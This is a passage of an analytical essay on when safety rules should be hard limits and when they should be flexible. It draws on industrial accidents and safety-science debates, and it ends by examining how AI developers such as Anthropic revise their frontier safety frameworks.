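2. Everyday work turns out to be looser than that. Units seldom depend on each other directly, but people follow the rules at first, partly to avoid punishment.
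3. The rules come to seem pointless, so each unit replaces them with methods that suit its own work. It still assumes that the other units follow the original rules.
4. A rare event makes the units depend on each other again, and their separate methods no longer fit together.

After the disaster, managers usually tighten the rules, which starts the cycle again.

Suppose electricians may tag a circuit only after switching it off. One crew starts hanging the tags early to save a trip, which is safe enough within the crew because its members always test the wires first. A cleaner from another firm then sees a tag and assumes the circuit is dead. The electricians could not have discovered this danger from their own experience, however skilled they were.

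Snook's model gives the critics a reason to distrust local judgement, but he also warns that "the tighter the rules, the greater the potential for sizable practical drift", which supporters of the New View can use against strict regimes. The warning is partly true by definition, though, because drift is measured from the rule. If drivers do 45 on a road with a limit of 30, raising the limit to 45 eliminates the drift but makes the road no safer for pedestrians.

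In other cases, loosening a rule does remove a danger. If every electrician hangs tags early, a rule that allows this and requires everyone to test the wires is safer than a stricter rule that a cleaner wrongly trusts. Leemann advises watching the work and asking operators to help write the procedure before it takes effect, which neither side would object to.

### Hopkins on rules and pressure

Hopkins focuses more on workers who have no rules to follow than on workers who depart from them. An operator told to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable must decide in the middle of a shift what "reasonably" means, whereas one told to stop the flow when a tank is 90% full has a clear limit to follow. In his paper on risk management and rule compliance, Hopkins argues that firms should combine the two by analysing their risks and then, where possible, turning the results into rules for the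 people who make the final decisions. He draws on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England the same year. He also wants similar rules for investment and design decisions, and notes that authorities have been willing to impose them.

One of his reasons is that people experienced in a job do not always understand its dangers. In 1974 an explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England killed 28 people after staff had fitted a temporary pipe to bypass a damaged reactor. Interviewed for The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Hopkins says that operating staff may know their work very well and still be unable to judge such a temporary fix. This is a serious difficulty for Dekker's motto that people are the solution, because the staff's adaptation to keep the plant running destroyed it.

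Hopkins also thinks rules protect workers from their employers. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, summarise his view that rules set out which risks are acceptable and act as a barrier against pressure to do more and riskier work. A junior technician who can point to a rule does not have to win an argument with a manager over whether a job is unsafe. Havinga and colleagues cite focus groups in which workers said procedures and formal policies gave them a reason to stop.

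Their own study complicates this. Over three months at a water company, one of the researchers watched maintenance crews, including six that repaired pipes and valves. Crews often stopped work, but usually by handing the job to another crew, such as one with an excavator. They saw this as finding the best way to finish the job, not as a decision about safety. Procedures sometimes led them to consider stopping, but they rarely did. If a crew could not follow a procedure at a site, the next crew would probably have the same problem, so handing the job over seemed pointless.

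The researchers conclude that companies should give crews other ways to complete a job, which the crews can arrange themselves. This seems right for burst pipes, but it is only weak evidence against Hopkins, who is mainly concerned with explosions and other major accidents. It does suggest that a rule protects workers better when the company has decided in advance what happens to the job once they stop work.

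Hopkins's criticism of Dekker follows from this concern with major accidents. Hopkins argues in *Safety Anarchism, Safety-II and Major Accident Risk* that Dekker's and Hollnagel's central ideas are irrelevant to managing the risk of such accidents and may even be dangerous. "Safety anarchism" is Dekker's name for trusting people more than process.

In his 2023 essay, Hopkins also attacks Dekker's account of causes. Dekker argues that conventional accident analysis relies on Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. He takes the law to imply that a great disaster must have an equally great cause, and objects that real disasters can grow out of small, ordinary features of normal work. Hopkins replies that the law does not require large effects to have large causes, since slight pressure on a trigger can kill someone without violating physics.

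More importantly, Dekker doubts that looking back at accidents is useful, since the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins answers that investigators do not need to predict anything, only to find "but-for" causes, conditions without which the accident would not have happened. At Zeebrugge, nobody could have predicted the disaster from the time pressure alone, but if the crew had been unable to sail with the doors open, the ferry would not have capsized as it did. This is a good defence of hard limits, because one limit that holds can stop an accident even when many other things have drifted. It does not refute Dekker's description of drift, which does not depend on his argument about Newton.

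### Limits that are worth their cost

Hollnagel warns that constraining variability also affects the outcomes people want. Leveson accepts that it sometimes does, but doesn't think this settles the matter. For example, pilots lock the cockpit door to keep out attackers. In 2015 a co-pilot of the German airline Germanwings waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. They might have survived if the door had been unlocked. Leveson still supports locking the door, because such cases are much rarer than those in which the lock keeps an attacker out.

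Rarity is only part of the reason, because the crew also cannot reliably tell the cases apart at the time. If pilots opened the cockpit door to anyone with a convincing reason, attackers would invent one. A locked door works partly because the person inside does not have to judge each request. Managers under commercial pressure can exploit exceptions in a similar way. If a crew may skip a gas test when production is urgent, managers will often say that it is urgent.

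Leveson's other reason for constraint is the lack of time in an emergency. A pilot with twenty seconds to prevent a crash cannot work out a response from first principles and has to rely on a trained procedure. If the procedure fails, the pilot must improvise, and Leveson wants airlines to train pilots for that too.

She does not want limits everywhere. Safety-III aims to design systems that let people vary what they do safely and that stay safe even if someone crosses a boundary. Her point about Fukushima was that operators can rescue a situation only if the design lets them. She bases this on three conditions from Rasmussen. People need a sign that something has gone wrong, accurate information while there is still time to act, and a means of intervening, such as an override or a way to undo a mistake.

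A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug may satisfy all three, if a monitor shows the reaction at once and an antidote is on the ward. Challenger's crew satisfied none of them. No instrument showed them that a seal was leaking, and nobody could shut down the boosters once they were burning. The managers on the ground had more information, but their last chance to act on it came before launch.

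A useful test of claims about resilience is whether people can notice trouble in time and reverse it. If so, a deviation that turns out badly may do little harm, and the organisation can learn from it. Otherwise, skill and flexibility come too late, and safety depends on not crossing the limit.

### Dekker's own account of drift

Dekker's 2011 book *Drift into Failure* describes much the same process as the critics do. In an interview with Mining Review, he says that fatal accidents come from everyday success, as people keep getting the job done under pressure to be faster and cheaper while their margins may be eroding. They do not seem, he says, to come from people breaking procedures. *Sidney Dekker*, a blog post by a quality specialist who admires his work, gives an example from equipment cleanliness checks. The checks gradually weaken as staff move the sampling points that are hard to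 reach, then shorten the waiting times when production is busy.

Dekker accepts most of the critics' premises but disagrees about the remedy. If people drift while doing what everyone around them considers normal, a manager who looks for violations will miss the drift. The Challenger case supports him on this point. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) accordingly list the belief that compliance is the key to safety among the "myths" that have helped to stall progress.

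Supporters add that strict rules make drift harder to see. On his website, Dekker argues that safety bureaucracy deprives organisations of knowledge they could use to work out where the next accident may happen. A pilots' forum post, *Face the Facts, Post Truth* (2018), quotes him saying that rules backed by sanctions put "downward pressure on honesty and openness". He includes among these golden rules and life-saving rules, which many firms use as hard limits.

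Critics accept part of this. Leveson describes schemes that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. People hid minor events that might have revealed the causes of serious accidents, so reported incidents fell while serious accidents increased. She also warns that rewarding strict obedience can lead employees to follow the letter of a standard while ignoring its purpose.

Research on enforcement suggests something similar. In *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, Lyneis and Madnick (2009) simulated how organisations learn from incidents. They distinguish tightening enforcement after an incident from asking why people broke the rule and whether the rule works. Enforcement can bring quick results, which reduce the pressure to ask the harder questions. Lyneis and Madnick conclude that managers committed to safety must also allow enough time for safety tasks.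 Like the simulation of Rasmussen's theory, theirs shows how such a process could work but not how often it happens.

The argument about secrecy is a good one, but Dekker's evidence is about punishment and gives no reason to make the limit itself negotiable. A firm can protect honest reporting by promising not to punish a crew that reports a skipped gas test, and still enforce the limit by refusing to let the next job start without a test.

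Openness is not enough to stop drift either. NASA recorded its decisions so thoroughly that Vaughan could draw on more than 122,000 pages of documents. The engineers and managers responsible for the boosters openly discussed the O-ring damage, analysed it and signed papers accepting it. Hidden deviation may be more dangerous than open deviation when there is a fixed standard and someone ready to enforce it, because deviations that are discovered then get corrected. Without such a standard, open discussion can lead to official approval of each new deviation.

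### Licence or excuse?

The movements' founders do not tell anyone to ignore hard limits. Dekker told Risk21 that safety anarchism does not mean having no rules. He called it "freedom in a frame", in which people use their own expertise within reasonable agreements. In his white papers, Hollnagel also warns about short-cuts. A manager who cites either man to justify skipping a gas test before welding is misusing his work.

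But they have made it easy to misuse. Dekker does not explain who sets the frame, how anyone would notice if it moved, or what should happen when an experienced crew with a good record wants to go outside it. His objection to golden rules also weakens the most familiar way of marking the frame's edges. And a manager can accurately cite EUROCONTROL's white paper for the statement that constraining variability is counterproductive, even if other passages in it are more careful.

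The claim that the movements cause this erosion is harder to support. The four disasters that Rasmussen names and the Challenger disaster all happened before Safety-II or Safety Differently existed. The people involved tolerated deviations because nothing had gone wrong so far, and they did not need a theory of performance variability to justify doing so. Hopkins says only that the movements' ideas may be dangerous, and neither he nor Leveson identifies a company that crossed a hard limit because it had adopted them.

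The new vocabulary could still have a small effect. A supervisor who once had to record a skipped test as a violation can now call it an adaptation, which sounds like something to encourage. That may lead to a useful conversation about why the crew skipped the test, or it may stop people from asking. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how often crews skip critical checks before and after a firm adopts the New View.

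## Which rules should bind and which should bend

Few people in the dispute want every rule to be equally strict. Hopkins calls risk management and rule compliance complementary. In Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), David Woods argues that organisations need both plans and people who are ready to revise them. A refinery that accepts this still has to decide how to write its gas-testing rule, who may change it and whether anyone may waive it.

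### Goals, processes and actions

Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, divide rules into three types by how much they leave open. A goal rule sets a result, such as releasing no more than 200 tons of mercury a year, and leaves the method to the factory. A process rule sets out how to reach a decision, for example by assessing the risks before any new task. An action rule prescribes what to do or what state to achieve, such as the height of the boards along the edge of a scaffold. A plant could write a rule for welding near gas pipes in any of these forms:

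| Type | Rule | What the welder must work out | When an inspector can spot a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Weld without igniting any gas | Where gas might be and how to deal with it | After a fire |
| Process | Before welding, assess the gas risk with the area's operator and agree precautions | Which precautions are enough | Before the weld if there was no assessment, but perhaps only after a fire if the assessment was poor |
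| Action | Do not start until a gas detector at the weld reads zero | Almost nothing | Before the weld |

The action rule is the easiest to follow and check, but it fits the fewest situations. It makes little sense in a workshop far from any gas pipe, so somebody adds an exemption for workshops, then a definition of "workshop", and the rulebook grows. The goal rule needs no exemptions, but it doesn't help the welder.

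Hale and colleagues also point out that somebody always has to work out an action rule. If the plant sets only a goal, the welder must do it on the spot. The choice between rules and judgment is therefore largely a choice about whose judgment to use, and when. An engineer writing the gas rule in an office has time and data from other plants, but may never have seen the place where the welder works. The welder can see it, but may have to decide at three in the morning with production stopped.

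Action rules suit hazards where people have to predict what others will do. Drivers, for example, need to know which side of the road everyone will use. The choice of rule also depends on who has to enforce or follow it. An inspector who distrusts a firm wants rules that are easy to check. Small firms often want clear instructions because they have nobody to turn a goal into a working method, and they tend to ignore process rules or adopt only the parts that look like common sense. Large firms with complex technology usually prefer goals. Hale and colleagues therefore favour goal and process rules for firms that can handle them, but their evidence is limited. They cite a study of electric utilities in which flexible environmental rules raised productivity and rigid ones lowered it. That study doesn't show how either kind of rule affects accidents.

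Gudela Grote, a psychologist at ETH Zürich who also contributed to the 2024 collection, would match the type of rule to how uncertain the situation is. If everyone knows the right action, an action rule is enough. If the action depends a little on conditions, the rule can include words such as "if needed". If people must choose between several actions using information that emerges during the job, they need a process rule. If nobody can reduce the uncertainty beforehand, a goal rule can at least set priorities.

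This is sensible advice for most work, but people can be very uncertain about what is happening and still know what to do. Suppose a drilling crew takes two pressure readings that should agree but don't. Grote's scheme points towards a process rule or a goal rule, because nobody knows what the readings mean. But the company could write a simple action rule telling the crew to stop and call the engineer if the readings disagree. This works only if stopping is safe. A pilot whose instruments disagree in mid-air cannot stop, so needs a process for working out which one to trust.

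### The rule-management cycle

Even a well-chosen rule can go out of date. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) were surprised by how little anyone had written about deciding which rules an organisation needs and keeping them appropriate. Hale and Borys later proposed a nine-step cycle for managing rules, which became practical advice for senior safety staff, according to HSM's *New guidance to help bosses better protect their workforces*. It begins with the rules already in use. Applied to the gas-detector rule, the nine steps come down to five stages:

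1. **Monitor use.** Supervisors watch how crews apply the rule and deal with exceptions. They find that crews test before the first weld of the day but rarely after a break.
2. **Find out why.** Supervisors and crews work out whether the problem lies in the rule or in the people who should be following it.
3. **Choose a response.** If the rule is good, supervisors enforce it. If it is bad or unnecessary, the plant redesigns or scraps it.
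4. **Reconsider the hazard.** Before writing a new rule, the plant asks what could go wrong, how to control it and whether the control needs a rule at all. A permanent detector with an alarm might do the job better.
5. **Introduce the new rule.** The plant writes, tests and approves it, trains people to use it, and starts monitoring again.

Finding out why people break a rule is the most important stage, because the same behaviour can have causes that need different responses. If the gas detectors are in a store fifteen minutes away, the plant should buy more of them. If crews are skipping tests in a workshop with no gas pipes, it should change the rule. If crews know the danger and skip the test because their supervisor doesn't mind, it should enforce the rule, starting with the supervisor. *Bending the rules* lists poor planning among the main reasons for violations, because it leaves people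 to solve problems as they arise, and rewriting the gas rule would not help crews in that position.

Vietnam Airlines builds part of this into its disciplinary guide, *Summary of consequences of safety behaviour*, which has a category for violations that the system induced, including those where an employee could not do the job within the rules and did it anyway. The employee receives mild disciplinary action and coaching on stopping the job and reporting the problem, and the manager receives coaching too. This is fairer than blaming the employee alone, but even mild punishment gives people a reason to keep quiet, and the cycle depends on them reporting the rules that don't work.

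Hale and colleagues want the people who follow a rule to help evaluate and rewrite it. They think this matters most for professionals such as doctors and pilots, who often see imposed rules as the work of outsiders who know the job only superficially. Grote similarly argues that people accept restrictions more willingly when they have chosen them and understand why they are necessary.

Hale and Borys proposed the cycle for field testing and did not claim to have shown that it reduces accidents. Applying it to hard limits is also risky. NASA went through much of the same cycle with the O-rings before the Challenger disaster, and moved the limit during its reviews.

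Hale and colleagues regret that firms cannot revise the detailed rules that regulators impose, because firms then stop thinking about their own risks and comply only with the letter of the law. This is a real drawback for most rules, but a firm's inability to revise a rule is an advantage when the rule sets a limit that the firm is tempted to move.

### Central control and guided adaptability

Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, ask what safety staff should do in their daily work. Under central control, which they sum up as "plan and conform", staff assume the plan is nearly complete. They analyse hazards, write controls, audit whether people follow them and report to managers. In a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, most respondents in every country checked compliance, wrote procedures and investigated accidents.

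Guided adaptability, or "plan and revise", treats the plan as a starting point that people will have to change as conditions change. Safety staff would still need much of what central control provides, but their work would shift towards:

- watching everyday work to learn where it differs from the plan, instead of auditing it
- moving people, money and equipment to crews that are under strain
- passing warnings between departments that would not otherwise hear them
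- working out how today's decisions could cause trouble later
- helping managers give up production for safety.

For example, staff might celebrate a tender the firm lost because its price included the cost of safety. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, since production pressure caused several of the workarounds in the field studies and a better-written rule does not give a crew more time. It would also be difficult for safety staff, who would have to challenge the managers who pay them. Provan and colleagues say that staff need independence and the authority to obtain extra resources. They call their account of the new role tentative and doubt that it describes current practice.

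Woods gives a good reason why adaptable organisations still need plans. People notice problems by comparing events with what they expected, and a plan helps set those expectations. A crew with a standard way of starting a pump is more likely to notice when a start is unusual.

Woods also argues that increasing the pressure to comply inevitably makes a system more brittle, meaning that its performance collapses faster when something happens that planners did not foresee. If he is right, every strict rule reduces an organisation's ability to adapt, and its benefits must justify that loss. But he draws heavily on space mission control and emergency medicine, where surprises are frequent. It is less clear that a strict rule on gas testing makes a welding crew worse at handling surprises.

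In Provan and colleagues' account of guided adaptability, safety staff decide which adaptations to support and which to "undermine", and sometimes insist on conformity. They are supposed to look for adaptations that increase risk, but they will struggle to recognise a risky adaptation if it rarely causes harm.

### A test for hard limits

The arguments so far suggest four conditions for making a rule a hard limit, which nobody may adapt on the spot:

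- **The harm is irreversible.** "Plan and revise" depends on having a chance to revise after a mistake.
- **Feedback is late or absent.** The rule-management cycle relies on people noticing how well a rule works, which they cannot do if the harm is rare or takes years to appear.
- **The person deciding gains from crossing the limit.** Hale and colleagues note that breaking a rule often brings money, comfort, saved effort or the approval of colleagues.
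- **People can state the boundary and check it.** An inspector can see whether a machine has its guard on without waiting for an accident, but cannot check "drive safely" in the same way.

There is reason to distrust a decision made on the spot when the harm would be irreversible, feedback is poor or the person deciding stands to gain. A hard limit is workable if people can check whether they are within it. If they can't, a firm may do better with a physical barrier, or with a process rule that gives the decision to someone who gains nothing from it. At Flixborough, for example, no simple number could have separated a safe temporary pipe from a dangerous one, but a rule could have required approval from an independent engineer.

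The gas test meets all four conditions. An explosion can kill people, most skipped tests have no visible consequence, skipping one saves time, and a supervisor can read the detector before the weld. Nobody on the shift should be able to waive the test. The plant can still change the rule through the cycle, as long as the people who approve the change are not the ones waiting for the weld.

The road-maintenance company's daily limit on vibrating tools is a borderline case. White finger can be permanent, it develops over years, and crews gain by finishing sooner. But the harm comes from long exposure, so one long day matters much less than one spark near a gas leak. The company also cannot properly check or enforce the limit while workers fill in their records from memory. A weekly cap with a timer on every tool might protect workers just as well and give them some freedom to finish a job.

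A French railway accident shows how the test can fail. In 1842 a train crashed and caught fire at Meudon, killing 55 passengers. Le Coze, in the opening chapter of the 2024 collection, explains that the controller had locked the carriage doors after departure, so many passengers could not escape. The purpose was presumably to stop people from getting out of a moving train. For that purpose, the rule meets all four conditions:

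- A fall from a train can kill.
- Passengers who open a door usually come to no harm, so they learn little about the danger.
- A passenger in a hurry gains by getting out early.
- Staff can easily check a lock.

The rule nevertheless trapped people in a fire, and the railway stopped locking the doors.

The test fails here because its conditions cover only the harm from crossing a limit, and keeping to a limit can also cause irreversible harm. A welder can safely wait for a gas reading, but waiting in a burning carriage can kill a passenger. Airlines accept a similar risk with locked cockpit doors. Before making a limit hard, a firm should ask whether people who obey it will always be safe. If not, it should compare the danger of crossing the limit with the danger of keeping to it, and look for a design that reduces both, such as a door that stays shut while the train moves but has an emergency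 release inside.

A firm should also keep the number of hard limits small. Hale, Borys and Adams (2011), in *Regulatory Overload*, warn that a rule that is useful by itself can do harm as part of a larger set. A label about a minor risk, for instance, may distract people from a label about a serious one. A crew with 200 supposedly absolute rules will probably decide for itself which ones matter.

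### Who sorts the rules?

Dekker accepts freedom within a frame, Hollnagel calls Safety-I and Safety-II complementary, and Leveson wants firm limits on some behaviour and room to vary elsewhere. All three can agree that some rules should bind and others should bend. A sceptic could object that this agreement settles very little, because they could still disagree about whether a particular rule is a hard limit.

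Each possible judge has a weakness:

- **Crews** know the work best, but they gain from looser limits and rarely see the worst accidents.
- **Managers** can weigh safety against other goals, but they answer for production.
- **Safety staff**, whom Provan and colleagues would trust with many of these decisions, usually depend on those managers for their jobs.
- **Regulators** are more independent of the firm, but they know less about its work. Hale and colleagues add that regulators are more likely to get the blame for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too strictly, which encourages them to add rules.

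The four conditions narrow the disagreement, because people can investigate how soon a mistake would become visible and who gains from making it. They also suggest that crews can report a rule that does not work and help rewrite it, while someone with less to gain decides whether it should be a hard limit. But a production manager and a safety engineer may still disagree about how likely an explosion is, and the plant's own record will seldom show who is right.

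Hale and colleagues describe a compromise that puts the burden of proof on companies, which must follow the regulator's action rules unless they show that their own are at least as effective. In a Dutch version, employers and unions write catalogues of good practice for their industry, and the government repeals its own detailed rules once inspectors have approved the catalogues.

This could work well for common injuries, where evidence builds up quickly. For rare disasters, a record without accidents cannot show whether a limit is needed, so whichever side has to prove its case from that record will usually lose. If a rule meets the four conditions and obeying it is safe, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to loosen it, because a mistaken exception may kill someone, which is worse than the time they would lose to a mistaken delay.

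## The case for flexible safety commitments at AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models write many of their own safety limits, so they can also loosen them. They set out these limits in frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe how a developer will assess and respond to severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

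In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the RSP and dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Several of its reasons resemble the New View's case against rigid rules. The comparison is an inference, because neither Anthropic nor Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, appeals to Safety-II or resilience engineering.

### What a framework contains

The original RSP consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous enough, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail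 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to fill in the higher levels once it knew more about the models that would need them.

A framework also covers the tests, called evaluations, that show how close a model is to a threshold, and who decides how to respond to the results. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

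Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses a similar design with different names. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes five "critical capability levels" in version 3.1, which Google published in April 2026. One of these levels is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Each level has an alert threshold just below it, and a model that crosses the threshold may reach the level before the next scheduled test.

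OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise ties safeguards to levels of capability. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, Astra became OpenAI's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards.

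These documents mix the types of rule that Hale and colleagues distinguish. "Test every three months" is an action rule, "have the chief executive approve the risk assessment" is a process rule, and "keep catastrophic risk low" is a goal.

Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI handle many of their legal duties in separate documents. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, while the company still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own approach. The companies therefore remain largely free to rewrite their voluntary documents.

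### Who can change the limits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets the same procedure for loosening a limit as for tightening one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences.

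Developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 2026, was the ninth version in under three years, and Google produced four editions in 23 months. A revision can make a framework stricter. Google's version 3.1 added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and raised the security Google recommends for models that cross its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds.

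Anthropic and OpenAI have also written exceptions that depend on what their rivals do. Under the first RSP, Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception. According to Williams and Freund, it let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to regulate the danger.

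OpenAI has a similar clause with more conditions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's. These conditions may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the framework was being rewritten.

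### Four lapses in the first year

The best evidence of how these rules work in practice comes from Anthropic's own review of its first year under the RSP. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the policy:

| What the policy required | What happened | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | Staff finished the latest round three days late | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
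| Specified placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy | Staff used different tasks, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first | Removed the ambiguity |
| Thorough testing of what a model can do | Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of it | Started tracking such gaps |
| A safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale | Staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the margin | Asked for informal estimates instead |

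In all four cases, work-as-done differed from what the policy's writers had imagined, but the differences do not all support the same remedy.

The replacement of the autonomy tasks fits Safety-II best. The people who chose the original tasks knew they were placeholders, and the staff who ran the tests thought they had found better ones. The tasks were meant to show whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic believes the new tasks measured this more accurately. Keeping the old tasks until the board amended the policy would have followed its wording but made the test less accurate.

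Anthropic also says teams used the three-day delay to improve their methods, which led to better evaluations. In the version 3.0 changelog, it explains that it lengthened the interval because teams with a test due every three months had put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. New View proponents expect this kind of conflict between a rule and its purpose, and asking why staff had missed the deadline was the right response.

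The delay was a poor reason to double the interval. Three days is about 3% of three months, so allowing an extra week would have covered it. Anthropic had a better reason if frequent testing left too little time for good testing, but it published no comparison of frequent tests with better ones. Less frequent testing also lets a model improve more between tests. If a model's ability at some dangerous task doubles every six months, it can improve by about 41% between tests three months apart ($2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$) and by 100% between tests six months apart. Anthropic kept a separate trigger for large increases in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. It could also have kept a quick test every three months and added a thorough one every six.

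The missing techniques were simply a shortfall. Testers need to draw out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They may have the model reason step by step before it answers, or give it several attempts and keep the best, which they call best-of-N. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

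$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

An attacker who can try ten times will probably succeed where a tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. Anthropic considered the risk of a serious underestimate low, and it had disclosed the limitations in its report on the model. But it does not suggest that leaving out the techniques improved the tests. Tracking the gaps, a conventional compliance measure, was the appropriate response here.

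The sixfold margin resembles the rules that the Dutch coke workers called impossible. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning well before a model reached a threshold, but it had no technique for confidently predicting what a larger model could do, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic had good reason to stop demanding a precision that nobody could deliver. But this did not justify a smaller margin, since engineers who cannot calculate a margin accurately usually make it wider.

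Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance, and the lapses support both conclusions. It also published the lapses, which is the kind of openness that Dekker thinks punishment discourages. However, in judging the risk, Anthropic was assessing its own breaches of rules it had written, and it then revised those rules itself.

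The 2024 revision also moved Anthropic's policy from action rules towards process rules and goals. Instead of fixing its tests in advance, the policy now required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Process rules and goals suit a capable organisation facing a lot of uncertainty, but they are harder for an outsider to check.

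### What version 3.0 changed

Before February 2026, Anthropic described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund read this as implying a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. People disagree about how firm it was, because its exception for careless rivals made it conditional, but many had understood it as binding. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, which is a much weaker commitment than a requirement to pause.

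Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised that, whatever other companies do, it would maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The change mainly affects stronger safeguards for future models, such as security roughly in line with level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Security at this level is meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic now recommends it for the whole industry at certain thresholds but no longer commits to reaching it alone.

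Anthropic replaced the old structure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not hard commitments, and Anthropic will grade its own progress toward them. It has also said it will try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A company can evidently do real work towards a non-binding goal. But Anthropic was moderately confident of meeting this goal when it set it, and might have built the system without a Roadmap.

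Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks. Each report must explain how dangerous the models are, how well the safeguards work and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers extremely capable models and the public version leaves out important information, although Anthropic says it is working towards regular review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the RSP changed since the previous report, so readers can follow changes to the policy's limits as well as the risks.

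Finally, Anthropic made some commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has an extremely capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own models until it does.
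- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that crossing one would be a clear event that could persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models came close to some thresholds, and no one could tell whether they had crossed them.

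A hypothetical test of biological knowledge shows how this can happen. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model could seriously help someone build a weapon. The test is easy, so 95% of models that could help would pass it, but so would 60% of models that could not. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops to about 3%. If it passes, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.95}{0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.60} \approx 0.28.$$

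Anthropic's models now pass most of the dangerous-capability tests that it can run quickly. It is reassuring when a model fails such a test, but a pass hardly changes the estimate of its risk. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more capable models exist by the time they finish.

Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution where the evidence was unclear. This was feasible for ASL-3 but might be impossible for the higher levels. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that nobody can currently achieve security level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also found the American government more interested in competitiveness and growth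 than in safety, so it could not count on regulation to make other developers take similar precautions.

The RSP gives most prominence to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company may also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

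### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

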